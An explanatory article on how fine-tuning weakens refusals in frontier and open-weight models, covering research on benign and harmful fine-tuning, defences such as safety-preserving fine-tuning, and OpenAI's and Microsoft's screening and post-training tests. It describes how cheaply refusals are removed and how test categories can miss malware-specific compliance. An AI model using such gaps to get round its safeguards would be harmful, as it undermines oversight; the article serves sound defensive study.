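# Fine-tuning restrictions on frontier models for cybersecurity and other dual-use work

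## What fine-tuning changes in a model, and why security work is hard to classify

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Companies use it to fit a general model to particular work, such as writing in a law firm's house style or sorting alerts the way a security team does.

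Frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, mostly come from a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that don't release the weights. Customers can use these closed models only through the provider's service, but some providers let customers train them further. In customer fine-tuning, the customer supplies the data, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer uses the resulting model without holding the weights. In provider fine-tuning, the provider designs and runs the training itself to make a variant for certain users. With open-weight models, anyone can download the weights and train them further without asking the provider.

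Restrictions on fine-tuning matter most in dual-use fields, where work can serve either protection or attack and the request often doesn't show which. Cybersecurity is the standard example. Fine-tuning can make a model better at finding software flaws, and can also weaken its trained habit of refusing requests that break the provider's policy.

### How refusals get into a model, and how fine-tuning reaches them

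Training a language model starts with an enormous body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. With enough repetition, the model learns a good deal about programming, networks and software flaws, because people have written so much about them. At this stage it will continue a text about stealing passwords as readily as one about baking bread.

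Models learn to refuse requests later in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make its models reason at length before they answer, which helps them follow the company's policies. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives stealing credentials as an example of a request that the company trains its models to refuse. The habit of refusing is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so further training can disturb it even when the customer doesn't intend it.

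A prompt can tell a model to answer in French or act as a security analyst, but it doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts from the same model. Someone who tries to get past a model's refusals by prompting is working against its training. Fine-tuning changes the weights that training produced, and the change affects every later request to the tuned version.

In supervised fine-tuning, the training data consist of example prompts paired with the answers wanted. Suppose a security team wants its alerts in a fixed format. One line of its file might pair the prompt "Forty failed logins on the payroll server, then one success at 03:12" with the answer "Severity: high. Likely password guessing. Lock the account." For a prompt x and a wanted answer made of the words y₁ to yₙ, training reduces the quantity

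−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which shrinks as the model gives each word of the wanted answer a higher probability. Nothing in the formula depends on the subject of the answer. It takes little data, too: OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements from 50 to 100.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, a grader scores the model's own attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so the model doesn't need fixed answers to copy. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives a worked example of a model that fills in security questionnaires for a fictional company, using the company's written policy. For each question, the model must give a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. Half the score depends on whether the label is right, and the other half comes from a second model, which rates the explanation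 between 0 and 1.

For example, one question might be whether the company encrypts data in transit. The policy mentions encryption only for stored data, so the right label is "needs review". If an answer has the label "yes" and explains that the company encrypts data both in transit and at rest, it gets 0 for the label and 0.5 for the explanation, for an overall score of 0.25. An answer with the right label and an explanation that notes the gap in the policy gets 1. The platform samples several answers to each training question, scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely.

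OpenAI warns that reinforcement fine-tuning cannot improve a model's performance on a task it never succeeds at, because there is no successful attempt to reward. A model that scores zero on a security task may be unable to do it, or it may be declining to try.

### Ability and willingness

Fine-tuning can change a model's ability, its willingness, or both. Ability here means what the model can do when refusals do not get in the way. Willingness means how often it carries out a certain kind of request instead of refusing, and the term is not a claim about the model's motives.

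A model's skill at security work can differ widely from its willingness to do it, as OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber show. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security work. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a test called RemoteExploitBench. Astra, in the configuration that OpenAI calls Daybreak Blue, refused all of them. Yet Astra has some skill at this kind of work. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

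The security training seems to have added some ability as well. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, though refusing fewer tasks could also raise a model's score. But OpenAI says the variant did better on most security tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The older security variant, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, well below the newer general model, so on this one test the choice of underlying model mattered more than the specialisation. All of these results are OpenAI's measurements of its own products.

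GPT-5.6 Cyber is closer to an example of a change in willingness alone. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* (Jungco, 2026) reports that it completed 95% of advanced security requests in OpenAI's internal testing, far more than the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI rated its dangerous capabilities at the same level as Sol's.

The distinction matters because some safeguards act on a model's willingness and others on its ability. Training a model to refuse lowers its willingness but leaves the ability in place. A provider can also try to remove the ability by filtering the training data or by "unlearning", which is training meant to erase particular knowledge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, lists both approaches among possible safeguards. They are likely to fail differently under fine-tuning. Refusals can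 weaken after training on quite ordinary material, as the experiments in the next section show. To restore erased knowledge, a customer must normally supply data that contain it, which at least gives the provider something to look for.

### Two requests that could come from either side

Security work is hard to classify because the same program can be used for defense or attack. An administrator who has installed a patch for a known flaw on 400 servers might ask a model for a program that tests whether the patch works. Checking the version number may not be enough, because a patch can install without taking effect. A convincing test attempts what an attacker would attempt and reports whether it succeeded. The administrator would use this program as a safety check on their own servers, but someone else could use it as the first step of a break-in on a stranger's unpatched server.

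An analyst at a bank might find an unknown program on a colleague's laptop, send the file to a model, and ask what the program does, which machines it contacts and how it avoids detection. She would use the answers to write rules that detect the program elsewhere in the bank. The malware's developer could send the same file with the same questions to learn which traits make it detectable before releasing the next version.

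In both cases, the classification depends on facts outside the text: who owns the machines, whether the owner agreed, and what happens to the answer afterwards. OpenAI gives a shorter example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a repair or an attack. It also concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have historically created friction for good-faith work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals to governments, again describes how the same capabilities help defenders find and fix flaws and help attackers exploit them.

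Providers use classifiers, separate models that label requests, answers or training data as allowed or suspicious. A classifier that sees only the text will flag some harmless requests and miss some malicious ones, and because attackers are rare, most of those it flags can be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 10,000 security requests are malicious, that a classifier catches 9 of those 10, and that its false positive rate (the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags) is 1%. It will flag about 100 harmless requests along with the 9 malicious ones, so more than 90% of the requests it flags are harmless. A less strict setting would flag fewer harmless requests but miss more malicious ones.

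One way to address this problem is to use information beyond the text of a request, so that the same request can get different answers depending on who sent it. Under trusted access, a provider checks a user's identity and purpose and then applies fewer restrictions. Providers can also add restrictions. OpenAI has trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk.

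Training files for security work are also hard to classify. A file of malware analyses from an antivirus company may look very much like one from a criminal group, and each example may be harmless on its own.

Biology raises the same problem. Advice on why a laboratory procedure keeps failing can help someone develop a treatment or a weapon. OpenAI therefore considers biological and chemical capabilities useful for discoveries and cures, but also believes they lower the barriers to weapons.

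### Five points at which a provider can restrict customisation

A provider that lets customers fine-tune models controls the whole process, from the choice of model to the finished product, and can intervene at five points.

1. Which models customers may tune. This caps the ability they start from. OpenAI's guides offer supervised fine-tuning on three models of its GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini. All four date from April 2025, far behind Astra.

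2. Who may tune them. OpenAI names fine-tuning access as a condition that can vary from one user to another, in the same group of safeguards as identity checks and established customer relationships.

3. What data the provider accepts. Data screening is automated checking of the customer's file before training starts. It can catch material that would add attack skills as well as material that would train refusals away, but only as far as the danger shows in the file.

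4. Whether the resulting model passes a test. In a post-training test the provider examines the tuned model before the customer may use it. OpenAI tests for 13 kinds of unwanted content and blocks a model that fails too often in any of them. Such a test mostly measures willingness.

5. How the provider monitors the model in use. A classifier that watches requests and answers is a separate model, so the customer's training does not touch it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents monitoring as one of several layers, there to raise an alert or limit the damage when another layer fails. It costs computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of one system, which OpenAI made mandatory for its most capable training runs, at roughly 20%.

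Limits on which models can be fine-tuned, and by whom, don't require anyone to judge content. They shut out plenty of legitimate work, but nobody can get around them by making an attack look like defence. Data screening, post-training tests and monitoring allow more work through but have to classify it, which is difficult, as the patch test and the malware sample show. The developer of an open-weight model fully controls only the decision to release it, since anyone who downloads the weights can train and run them elsewhere.

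### The High and Critical levels

Developers need a measure of capability to decide which models are too capable to open to fine-tuning. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, the second version of which is dated 15 April 2025. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds for cybersecurity.

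Under OpenAI's definition, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this either by automating cyber operations from end to end against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent defences) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" (flaws useful in a real operation).

Critical also has two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that a model equipped with tools can produce working zero-day exploits, from minor to the most serious, against many well-defended critical systems in actual use, with no person helping it. (An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched.) The second is that the model can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attack strategies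 against hardened targets when given "only a high level desired goal".

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of this version, distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open unprecedented ones. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one with Critical capability also needs them during development. The framework commits OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

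OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, repeated the Critical definition almost word for word. Constantin reports that eleven days later OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework. In November, The Insider still explained GPT-6 Cyber's Critical rating in the same terms.

Both levels describe ability, which OpenAI measures by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, since a determined attacker might get past the refusals. Fine-tuning that only removes refusals therefore doesn't change a model's level, but it does remove one of the safeguards that made the model acceptable to deploy at that level. OpenAI's rules partly reflect this, since they list enabling fine-tuning on an existing model as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of capabilities and safeguards. But a model fine-tuned from one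 below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly.

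## Experiments on how ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Meta had already released the weights of its Llama 2 models, so users could fine-tune those too. That October, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, reported that training either model on harmless data made it refuse less.

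The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, where they controlled only the data and the number of passes through it. They fine-tuned the small chat version of Llama 2 themselves, using the official settings. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and also trained Llama on a set of questions about images. Each run made one pass through the data.

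The test for refusals used 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 activities that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, such as writing malware. GPT-4 compared each answer with these policies and scored it from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
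| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 | Image questions | 0% | 18.8% |

Each model got the same standing instructions before and after training, so the instructions can't explain the rise. Most answers still scored below 5, and the score measures how badly an answer breaks a policy, not how much damage someone could do with it. On Llama, larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally weakened refusals further.

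Refusals consistently weakened more in four categories, including malware, than in the others. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety training covered some categories better than others, but they couldn't confirm this. They also found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 deliberately harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, removed most of its refusals.

Both models are now obsolete, but newer ones show the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes. The share of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen. These models are small, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether frontier models react the same way.

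### Why harmless data has this effect

Qi and colleagues suggested that a model might forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training that rewards helpful answers might weaken its tendency to refuse. General forgetting doesn't fit the later results very well. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% while its refusals collapsed. Llama's score fell by almost 14 points, so the training did wider damage to that model as well.

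Another explanation is that safety training is shallow. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several versions of this idea: safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, it may depend on a small share of the weights, or the model may revert towards what it learned from its far larger original training data. Guo and colleagues have some evidence for the first version. When they forced a tuned model to begin its answer with an apology, unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% without any retraining. The same method worked less well in a model with less safety training, where unsafe answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9%.

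The format of the training data also matters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which lists, bullet points and mathematical formats did the most harm. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025), which used medical, coding and science data, reports that reformatting the answers was enough to strengthen or weaken refusals. A provider that screens a customer's file for dangerous subjects would not detect this effect of formatting.

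Researchers disagree about whether refusals hold up better when the customer's data resemble the original safety data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) compares harmless data sets with high and low similarity to the safety data, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* cites it as evidence that similarity can override safety training. *DataRx* (2026) instead describes earlier work that attributes weaker refusals to differences between the customer's data and the safety data.

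The most detailed dispute is about gradients. A gradient has one number for each of the model's weights, and together these numbers give the direction of change that would increase the training error fastest. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) computed one gradient for the customer's task and another for refusing harmful requests, and compared their directions during training. The similarity was close to zero and often negative, so a training step that improved maths or code often also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

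They also found that the refusal gradient is unusually concentrated in a few directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, ten directions accounted for 85% of its strength, compared with 45% for the maths gradient and 35% for the code gradient. On this account, task training moves the weights in many directions, including some of the few that refusals depend on.

Guo and colleagues dispute that conflict between gradients is the main reason fine-tuning weakens refusals. They reason that if it were, training on data with little conflict should leave refusals intact. But when they trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, it still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. A second way of picking the examples gave 66.7%. So conflict seems to make the damage worse without being necessary for it. However, Guo and colleagues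 chose their examples before training started, and an example that doesn't conflict with refusals at first may do so later, so their results don't rule out Zhang and colleagues' account.

Guo and colleagues propose that the tuned model still detects that a request is harmful, but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. To test this, they copied the final layer's internal state at the point where the answer begins from the model before fine-tuning into the tuned model. This restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. Retraining on only 10 safety examples then reduced unsafe answers to zero, which would be surprising if the model had to learn from scratch what to refuse.

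In both accounts, refusals depend on a small number of directions in the weights. A small disturbance can therefore do a lot of damage, but a provider also has relatively little to protect or repair.

### Defences applied during training

The simplest defence is to mix safety examples, harmful requests paired with refusals, into the customer's data. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two errors,

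α · (error on safety examples) + (1 − α) · (error on the customer's examples),

where α sets how much weight safety gets. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with Alpaca. Adding 250 safety examples reduced the share of fully harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 500 reduced it to 19.7%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, so more examples didn't reliably help, and none of the mixtures came close to the original 5.5%. Zhang and colleagues add that the best α differs from task to task, which is awkward for a provider that runs jobs for many customers. *DataRx* describes attempts to make the mixture work better, for instance by rewriting the safety examples in the format of the customer's data.

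A second approach limits how much training can change the weights. The most common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. After 100 Alpaca examples with LoRA, Guo and colleagues' Llama model gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than before training. After 5,000 examples, the figure was 44.8% for Llama but only 9.1% for Qwen. According to *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), commercial services typically use LoRA or something similar, so the 75.4% from unrestricted training probably overstates the effect of a small customer job.

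*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes a trade-off between weak limits, which don't hold against deliberately harmful data, and strong ones, which keep the model from learning the customer's task.

Zhang and colleagues' method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), tries to escape this trade-off by blocking only the movements that threaten refusals. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of the customer's examples and compute the task gradient.
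2. Take a single safety example, a question about bypassing safety checks with a polite refusal as the answer, and compute the safety gradient.
3. Multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. If the sum is zero or more, they don't conflict, and training uses the task gradient unchanged.
4. If the sum is negative, find the strongest directions of the safety gradient. About 10 to 20 are enough.
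5. Subtract from the task gradient whatever part of it lies along those directions, and update the weights with the rest.

With the gradients arranged as matrices, step 5 is

G = Gᵤ − U Uᵀ Gᵤ,

where Gᵤ is the task gradient and the columns of U are the safety directions. A made-up model with two weights shows the idea. If the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (−3, 4), the sum in step 3 is −3, so they conflict. SPF removes the −3 and trains with (0, 4). The second weight changes as the task requires, and the first, on which refusals depend, stays where it is.

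Zhang and colleagues report these results for Llama-3.1-8B after five passes through the data. "Harmful answers" is the share of harmful requests that the model answered, and the code task is writing database queries in SQL.

| Training data | Harmful answers: before / ordinary training / SPF | Task score: before / ordinary training / SPF |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1.5% / 7.6% / 0% | 76.7 / 84.9 / 84.7 |
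| SQL code | 1.5% / 28.5% / 0% | 26.4 / 98.3 / 98.0 |
| Deliberately harmful | 1.5% / 95.5% / 1.9% | no task |

SPF barely reduced task performance. It raised computing time from 1.26 to 1.61 hours on a mixture of maths and harmful data. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results, although Mistral, which refused less to begin with, still answered 4.2% of harmful requests after SPF training on code. Prompts designed to get past refusals still sometimes worked. The most effective kind succeeded in 17.6% of cases against the SPF version of Llama, compared with 73.5% against the original model.

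These results are impressive, but they come from the method's inventors, who tested it on models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues also show that a short test can make a defence look stronger than it is. With DeepAlign, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, Llama answered 10.8% of harmful requests after five passes through the SQL data and 25.0% after twenty. They report that SPF also held up over longer training.

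### Comparing defences on equal terms

Researchers who propose defences usually choose their own tests. Hossain and colleagues found that over 60% of 24 defences from roughly a year of research used a combination of data sets that no other method had used. Their toolkit, SafeTuneBed, tests defences on the same seven tasks: classifying sentences by sentiment, sorting news, solving school maths problems, summarising dialogues, writing SQL, and following the Alpaca and Dolly instructions. Each task comes in three versions, with 0%, 5% or 30% harmful examples. The toolkit then measures harmful answers and general ability.

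In a demonstration on Llama 2, Lisa, a defence that alternates between training on the customer's examples and on safety examples, preserved refusals less well than plain LoRA when the customer's data were harmless. Up to 39% of the Lisa model's answers to harmful requests contained no refusal, against at most 25% for LoRA. With 30% harmful data in Alpaca, Lisa did much better, at 18.6% against 38.5%. A provider whose customers are nearly all honest could therefore make its models less safe by adopting a defence that researchers had tested mainly against attackers.

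The measurements are rough, especially on security questions. SafeTuneBed counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot", and separately has a GPT model rate its harmfulness from 1 to 5. In one published example, a tuned model declined to write a password-cracking program and explained how to store passwords safely. The phrase check would count this as a refusal, but the GPT model gave it a 3.

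### Security data

*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) examines fine-tuning on security data. The tuned models scored up to 92.5% on CyberMetric, a test of security knowledge, but became easier to manipulate through their input and more likely to disclose sensitive information. The paper leaves remedies to future research.

None of the defence experiments by Qi, Guo, Zhang, Hossain and their colleagues used security data, so they don't fill this gap. The closest data they used was SQL, which raises few of the same questions.

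These defences may not suit a security company even if they work as intended. All the tests count an answer to a malware request as a failure, but a company that analyses malware may have good reason to want one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, for instance, SPF cancelled nearly all of the effect of training on examples of compliance with harmful requests. It would probably do much the same to a security company's examples of legitimate exploit tests, because it responds to the direction of the gradient and has no information about who owns the servers being tested. SPF also left the maths and SQL models refusing more harmful requests than they had before training, and neither of the two safety metrics would show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless ones too.

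A provider might want to loosen refusals on security while keeping those on, say, biological weapons. In a side experiment by Zhang and colleagues, safety examples about one kind of harm protected mainly against that kind and not always against others, which is mildly encouraging. But a single general example protected against malware, fraud and privacy violations, which suggests that the refusals share much of the same mechanism and may be hard to separate. To find out, researchers would need to score a defence on two lists of test requests, one that the model should answer for a vetted security customer and one that it should still refuse.

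### How far a closed model resembles an open-weight one

*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is a policy brief for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, written by the same seven researchers as the 2023 study and based on its results. They argue that a closed model that customers can fine-tune has a similar risk profile to an open-weight model. They advise policymakers to focus less on whether the weights are public and more on how people use models and on reducing risks. They also want providers to warn customers that fine-tuning may remove a model's refusals.

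The experiments support part of this. Removing refusals was about as cheap and easy on GPT-3.5 Turbo as on Llama 2, and as far as the researchers could tell, their training files didn't trigger any of OpenAI's checks. If trained refusals were the only safeguard, closed and open-weight models would offer about the same protection against misuse.

They aren't the only safeguard, though. Someone who tunes an open-weight model until it writes malware can leave out SPF or any other defence, and no developer can recall the copy. With a closed model, the provider can still monitor requests, block answers, delete the tuned model and close the account. Qi and colleagues wrote that closed services have "far more control over the training process", and the brief concedes that closed models may be better suited to safeguards, though customers would lose some privacy if companies inspected all their data.

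These powers have limits. A post-training test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Qi and colleagues found that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to 4.2% of requests in their standard test, but to 63.3% under a condition the test didn't include. Withdrawal also comes too late for any malware the model has already written. OpenAI has used both screening and post-training tests, and other researchers have tried to detect harmful training jobs directly. How effective the provider's control is depends on how well such checks work.

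The brief's comparison is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is closest to true for a provider that sells fine-tuning and pays little attention to what customers do with it. In that case, the closed model could even be more dangerous than open-weight models, if it is more capable than all of them.

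## OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service: its checks and its closure

OpenAI has screened customers' training data since it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. It opened a newer model, GPT-4o, a year later. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) describes two further safeguards: continuous automated safety tests of the tuned models, and monitoring of how customers use them. OpenAI has been closing the service since May 2026, so these checks now apply to a shrinking group of customers.

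### One job from upload to release

Suppose a security company wants GPT-4.1 mini to write malware reports in its house format and has 400 old reports to train on. It uploads a file with one example per line, each pairing an analyst's notes with the finished report. It then starts a fine-tuning job by choosing the file, the base model and the training method.

OpenAI screens a customer's data when the fine-tuning job starts, not when the customer uploads the files. According to its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, the screening is automated and takes longer for larger files. Customers can submit up to 50,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and OpenAI screens both files. Once a file has passed, the customer can reuse it in later jobs without waiting again.

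In 2023 OpenAI said it did the screening with its Moderation API, a classifier that developers can also run on their own text, and with a moderation system based on GPT-4. OpenAI's current fine-tuning guides don't name the systems.

If a file fails, the job stops with an error message. A customer posted the message in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. It lists two possible reasons: the file contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or it is an attempt to create model outputs that violate them. "Too many" implies that a few violating examples may get through, but the message doesn't include the limit or identify the lines at fault.

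If the file passes, OpenAI trains the model. In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI saves a full copy of the model after each pass through the data and keeps the last three. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer can pause a job and try the partly trained model, but only after OpenAI has put it through the normal safety screening.

When training ends, OpenAI runs its post-training test, with a threshold for each of the 13 categories of unwanted content. If the model fails f of the n examples in a category, and t is the highest share of failures that OpenAI accepts there, the rule amounts to

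block the model if f / n > t in at least one category.

OpenAI's guides don't give values for n or t. Each category has its own limit, so a perfect result on hate speech can't offset a poor one on self-harm.

If a model fails, the customer gets a message naming the categories it failed, and can change the training data and try again. Once a model passes, it gets an identifier and the customer can use it like any other OpenAI model. OpenAI still advises customers to test for themselves whether the model suits their purpose.

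The post-training test matters more in reinforcement fine-tuning than in supervised fine-tuning. Screening can inspect the answers that a model will learn to give in supervised fine-tuning, but a reinforcement fine-tuning file doesn't contain those answers. The test is also the main protection when harmless data weaken a model's refusals, as in Qi and colleagues' experiments, because screening would find nothing harmful in the file.

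### No category for cybersecurity

The 13 categories cover hate (with and without threats), threatening harassment, violence, sexual content (with a separate category for content involving minors), self-harm (intent and instructions), two levels of sensitive data, propaganda, illicit acts, and advice that violates OpenAI's policies. There is no separate category for cybersecurity, biological weapons, or chemical weapons.

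Malware most likely falls under "illicit", which OpenAI defines as content that "gives advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts", such as how to shoplift. This is an inference from the wording, since OpenAI doesn't mention malware there. The separate "advice" category is vague enough to cover malware too.

If malware shares a category with shoplifting, the test could easily miss a model that has stopped refusing only malware requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the illicit category has 200 test requests, 10 of them about malware, and that OpenAI blocks a model that fails more than 10% of the category. A model that complies with all 10 malware requests and refuses the other 190 has a failure rate of 5%, so it passes. If malware had its own category, the failure rate there would be 100%. This problem is plausible because malware was one of the four categories in which Qi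 and colleagues saw refusals weaken most.

The test could also wrongly fail the model of the security company with the 400 reports. That model is supposed to explain how malicious programs work, and a test for illicit advice might count such explanations as failures. The company would then get a message containing the word "illicit" and have to guess which reports to remove. OpenAI suggests retraining on data aimed at the failed category and points to its Model Spec, a public document of rules and examples for its models' behaviour. That's reasonable advice for a shop whose customer-service model has turned rude, but it doesn't help much when the customer is paying for the behaviour that fails the test.

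None of the 13 categories measures ability, so a model that had learned to find software flaws faster would pass if it still refused everything it refused before.

### Microsoft's checks on the same models

Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and runs its own checks when customers fine-tune them there. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes these checks for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which were then the most advanced models that Azure customers could fine-tune.

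The procedure has the same two stages. Microsoft first checks the training data for four types of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it detects harmful content above a set level of severity, the job fails. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and checks its answers for the same four types of harm. If the model produces them too often, the customer can't deploy it.

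| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Published categories | 13, for the tuned model | 4, for the file and the tuned model |
| What a customer learns about a rejected file | It breaks the usage policies | Which types of harm it contains |
| What a customer learns about a blocked model | Which categories it failed | Which types of harm it produced |
| Cost of a failure | For reinforcement fine-tuning, charges for training time but not for safety tests | No charge for the training run |

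Microsoft tells customers more about a rejected file than OpenAI does. Its sample message lists "hate_fairness, self_harm, violence" as the reasons and asks the customer to fix the data and try again. But the customer still has to find the offending examples. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, an Azure customer whose data included dialogue from films and television complained that Microsoft didn't show which rows were at fault. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI.)

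Microsoft's published list covers less of cybersecurity than OpenAI's does. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's "illicit" category, and malware doesn't fit any of its four types of harm. Microsoft may run other checks it doesn't describe, and may have changed its list since it wrote about GPT-4o.

The thresholds are also the same for everyone. Azure customers can configure the content filters that run while a model is in use, but not the thresholds of the fine-tuning checks. Microsoft describes no way for a security company to get a looser test by showing that it does legitimate work, and OpenAI's guides don't mention one either. Both companies built the checks for customers they know little about, unlike the trusted-access programmes that OpenAI later set up for security work.

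Microsoft is more careful about confidentiality. It runs the checks in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the customer's other Azure resources, and doesn't store training data for the checks. It keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". This should appeal to a company whose malware samples come from its clients' networks, but it leaves little evidence for anyone who later wants to know why a dangerous model passed.

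Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)* describes data screening in almost the same terms as OpenAI does. The screening starts when the fine-tuning job does, covers both files and has the same limits of 50,000 and 1,000 examples.

### Complaints about rejected files

OpenAI's forum has many complaints from customers who believe the screening rejected harmless data. The complaints show what a customer can and can't do after a rejection, but not how often harmless data is rejected, because customers whose files pass have little reason to post and other readers can't inspect the files.

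*Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* begins with an academic's failed attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o mini to classify political statements, some of them crude. The same task had worked with GPT-3.5. OpenAI's system also rejected the researcher's next dataset, a public benchmark of political tweets. OpenAI Support recommended reviewing the data, changing or removing problematic examples, and checking the file with the Moderation API beforehand. Removing examples would have spoiled the researcher's comparison with other models.

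Other customers in the thread had already tried the Moderation API. One found 17 suspicious examples out of 900 and removed them, but the job still failed. Another reported that no example had scored above 0.12 in any category, on a scale from 0 to 1. A third got a file accepted by dropping every line that scored above 0.001 and then deleting a few that mentioned politics. That cut the file from 120 lines to 15, and the minimum was 10.

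The opposite also happened when one customer successfully trained on examples that the Moderation API had flagged. Several customers concluded that the screening used a different system from the public one, which fits what OpenAI had announced in 2023. If a second system based on GPT-4 also screens the file, passing the Moderation API doesn't guarantee that the file will be accepted, and OpenAI Support's advice was incomplete.

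The only method that customers found reliable was to split the file into pieces and submit them one at a time. OpenAI could spare them this by naming the lines at fault, but that would also help people with bad intentions trim a file until it passed. OpenAI doesn't give this as its reason in the thread. The academic and at least one other customer wrote to the company asking for an exception or an explanation, and reported weeks later that nobody had answered.

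None of these complaints concerns security data, but one describes a similar problem. A customer found it "effectively impossible" to train a model for content moderation, because such a model has to be trained on examples of the material it should catch. A company that wants a model to recognise phishing emails would probably have the same trouble, because its training data would have to include phishing emails.

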